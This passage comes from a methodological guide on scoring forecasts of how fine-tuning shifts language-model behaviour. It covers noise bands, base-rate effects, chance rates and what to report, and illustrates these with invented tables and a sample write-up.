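The result shouldn't depend on the exact width of the band. The evaluator can check this by recalculating the score, the chance rate and the number of moves for several widths. The table shows these values for the two-way predictor and two other forecasters, B and C. All the figures are invented.

| Width of the band | Moves | "Always up" | Two-way predictor | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
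|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the agreed width | 120 | 70 (58%) | 74 (62%) | 80 (67%) | 71 (59%) |
| Agreed width | 80 | 50 (63%) | 55 (69%) | 58 (73%) | 58 (73%) |
| 1.5 times | 40 | 28 (70%) | 29 (73%) | 34 (85%) | 28 (70%) |
| Twice | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) | 15 (75%) |

Most of the two-way predictor's improvement from 62% to 80% accuracy as the band widens is a base-rate effect rather than skill. Rises are more common among the large changes, so "always up" also reaches 80%. The predictor's lead over "always up" is small at first and then disappears.

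Forecaster B's lead grows from 8 points to 15 as the band widens. Real skill tends to produce this pattern, because a wider band removes cases that were decided by noise. However, the last row has only 20 moves, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Forecaster C does well only at the agreed width. If the evaluator chose that width after seeing the results, that choice probably produced the lead. If the evaluator fixed it beforehand, the test at that width is still valid, but a result this fragile needs to be repeated on new data. Each row also contains the moves in the rows below it, so the four rows are not independent confirmations.

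In their first set of comparisons, Zhao and colleagues scored only pairs whose final losses differed by more than 0.006 nats, about one standard deviation across seeds. The results were stable when they changed this threshold to 0, 0.003 or 0.012.

An evaluator who wants to report the best of several bands can still get a fair p-value by repeating the whole search after every permutation. The p-value is the share of permuted sets whose best lead is at least as large as the best lead in the real data.

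Three-way calls are harder to check because a forecaster's answer depends on the width of the band. A forecaster who expects a rise of 3 points should answer "up" if the band is ±2 and "no change" if it is ±4. Rescoring the same answers with a different band penalises forecasters for following the instructions. The evaluator should therefore ask for predicted sizes or for a separate answer at each width.

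### What to report

Readers need eight things to judge a result:

- the target, including which quantity the forecast is about, which direction counts as "up", and whether it concerns one run or the average over seeds
- the number of seeds on each side, and how many runs, datasets and baselines lie behind the outcomes
- the noise band, how the evaluator calculated it, and when
- the full table of calls against outcomes
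- the tie rule
- the chance rate, for the best predictor without skill as well as for a coin
- the ceiling, and how the evaluator estimated it
- the score with and without the no-change outcomes

The forecasting prompt by Lin and colleagues is a good template for specifying the target. It has fields for the metric, the method of combining results, the definition of a gain and its sign. The sign is easy to overlook, but it is needed because a higher value is better for accuracy and worse for loss.

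Error bars also need an explanation of which sources of variation they cover, how they were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. All three items are on the author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

Leaving out no-change outcomes can make even a control look accurate. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), researchers altered one small part of a language model at a time and predicted in advance whether this would make the model favour the number 17 over 23. They classed effects of 0.05 nats or less as unresolved. At one site, a control alteration of matched strength met the prediction at 20 of 36 doses, went the other way at 2 and was unresolved at 14. The control's success rate was 56% across all 36 doses, but it would be 91% if the unresolved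 doses were left out.

Here is a short invented write-up of the two-way predictor's results:

> The forecaster predicted whether fine-tuning on each of ten datasets would raise or lower 20 behaviours in the next training run. We did one training run per dataset and compared each resulting model with the original. Among changes outside the noise band, the forecaster got 69% of directions right, compared with 50% expected from coin flips (p = 0.001).

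The write-up gives the target, the seeds, the tie rule and a chance rate. It leaves out the width and date of the band, the table, the ceiling and the score with no-change outcomes included. As a result, readers can't tell that the 69% covers only 80 of the 200 predictions or that "always up" would get 63%. The p-value also treats moves from the same run as independent. A fuller version needs only a few more sentences:

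> Before collecting forecasts, we set a noise band of ±4 points, twice the standard deviation across seeds. Of the 200 changes, 120 fell inside the band. The forecaster called 55 of the other 80 correctly (69%), compared with 50 (63%) for "always up" and an estimated ceiling of 96%. The forecaster and "always up" disagreed on 35 of those 80 changes, and the forecaster was right on 20 of them (p = 0.41). A test of the forecaster against coin flips, with the ten runs as the units, gave p = 0.08. With half credit for changes inside the band, the forecaster scores 57.5% and "always up" scores 55%, with an estimated ceiling of 68%. The full table of calls and outcomes is attached.

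The authors could add most of this later from their own records, but they can't choose the band in advance once they've seen the results. If they chose it afterward, they should say so and show the scores for a range of widths.
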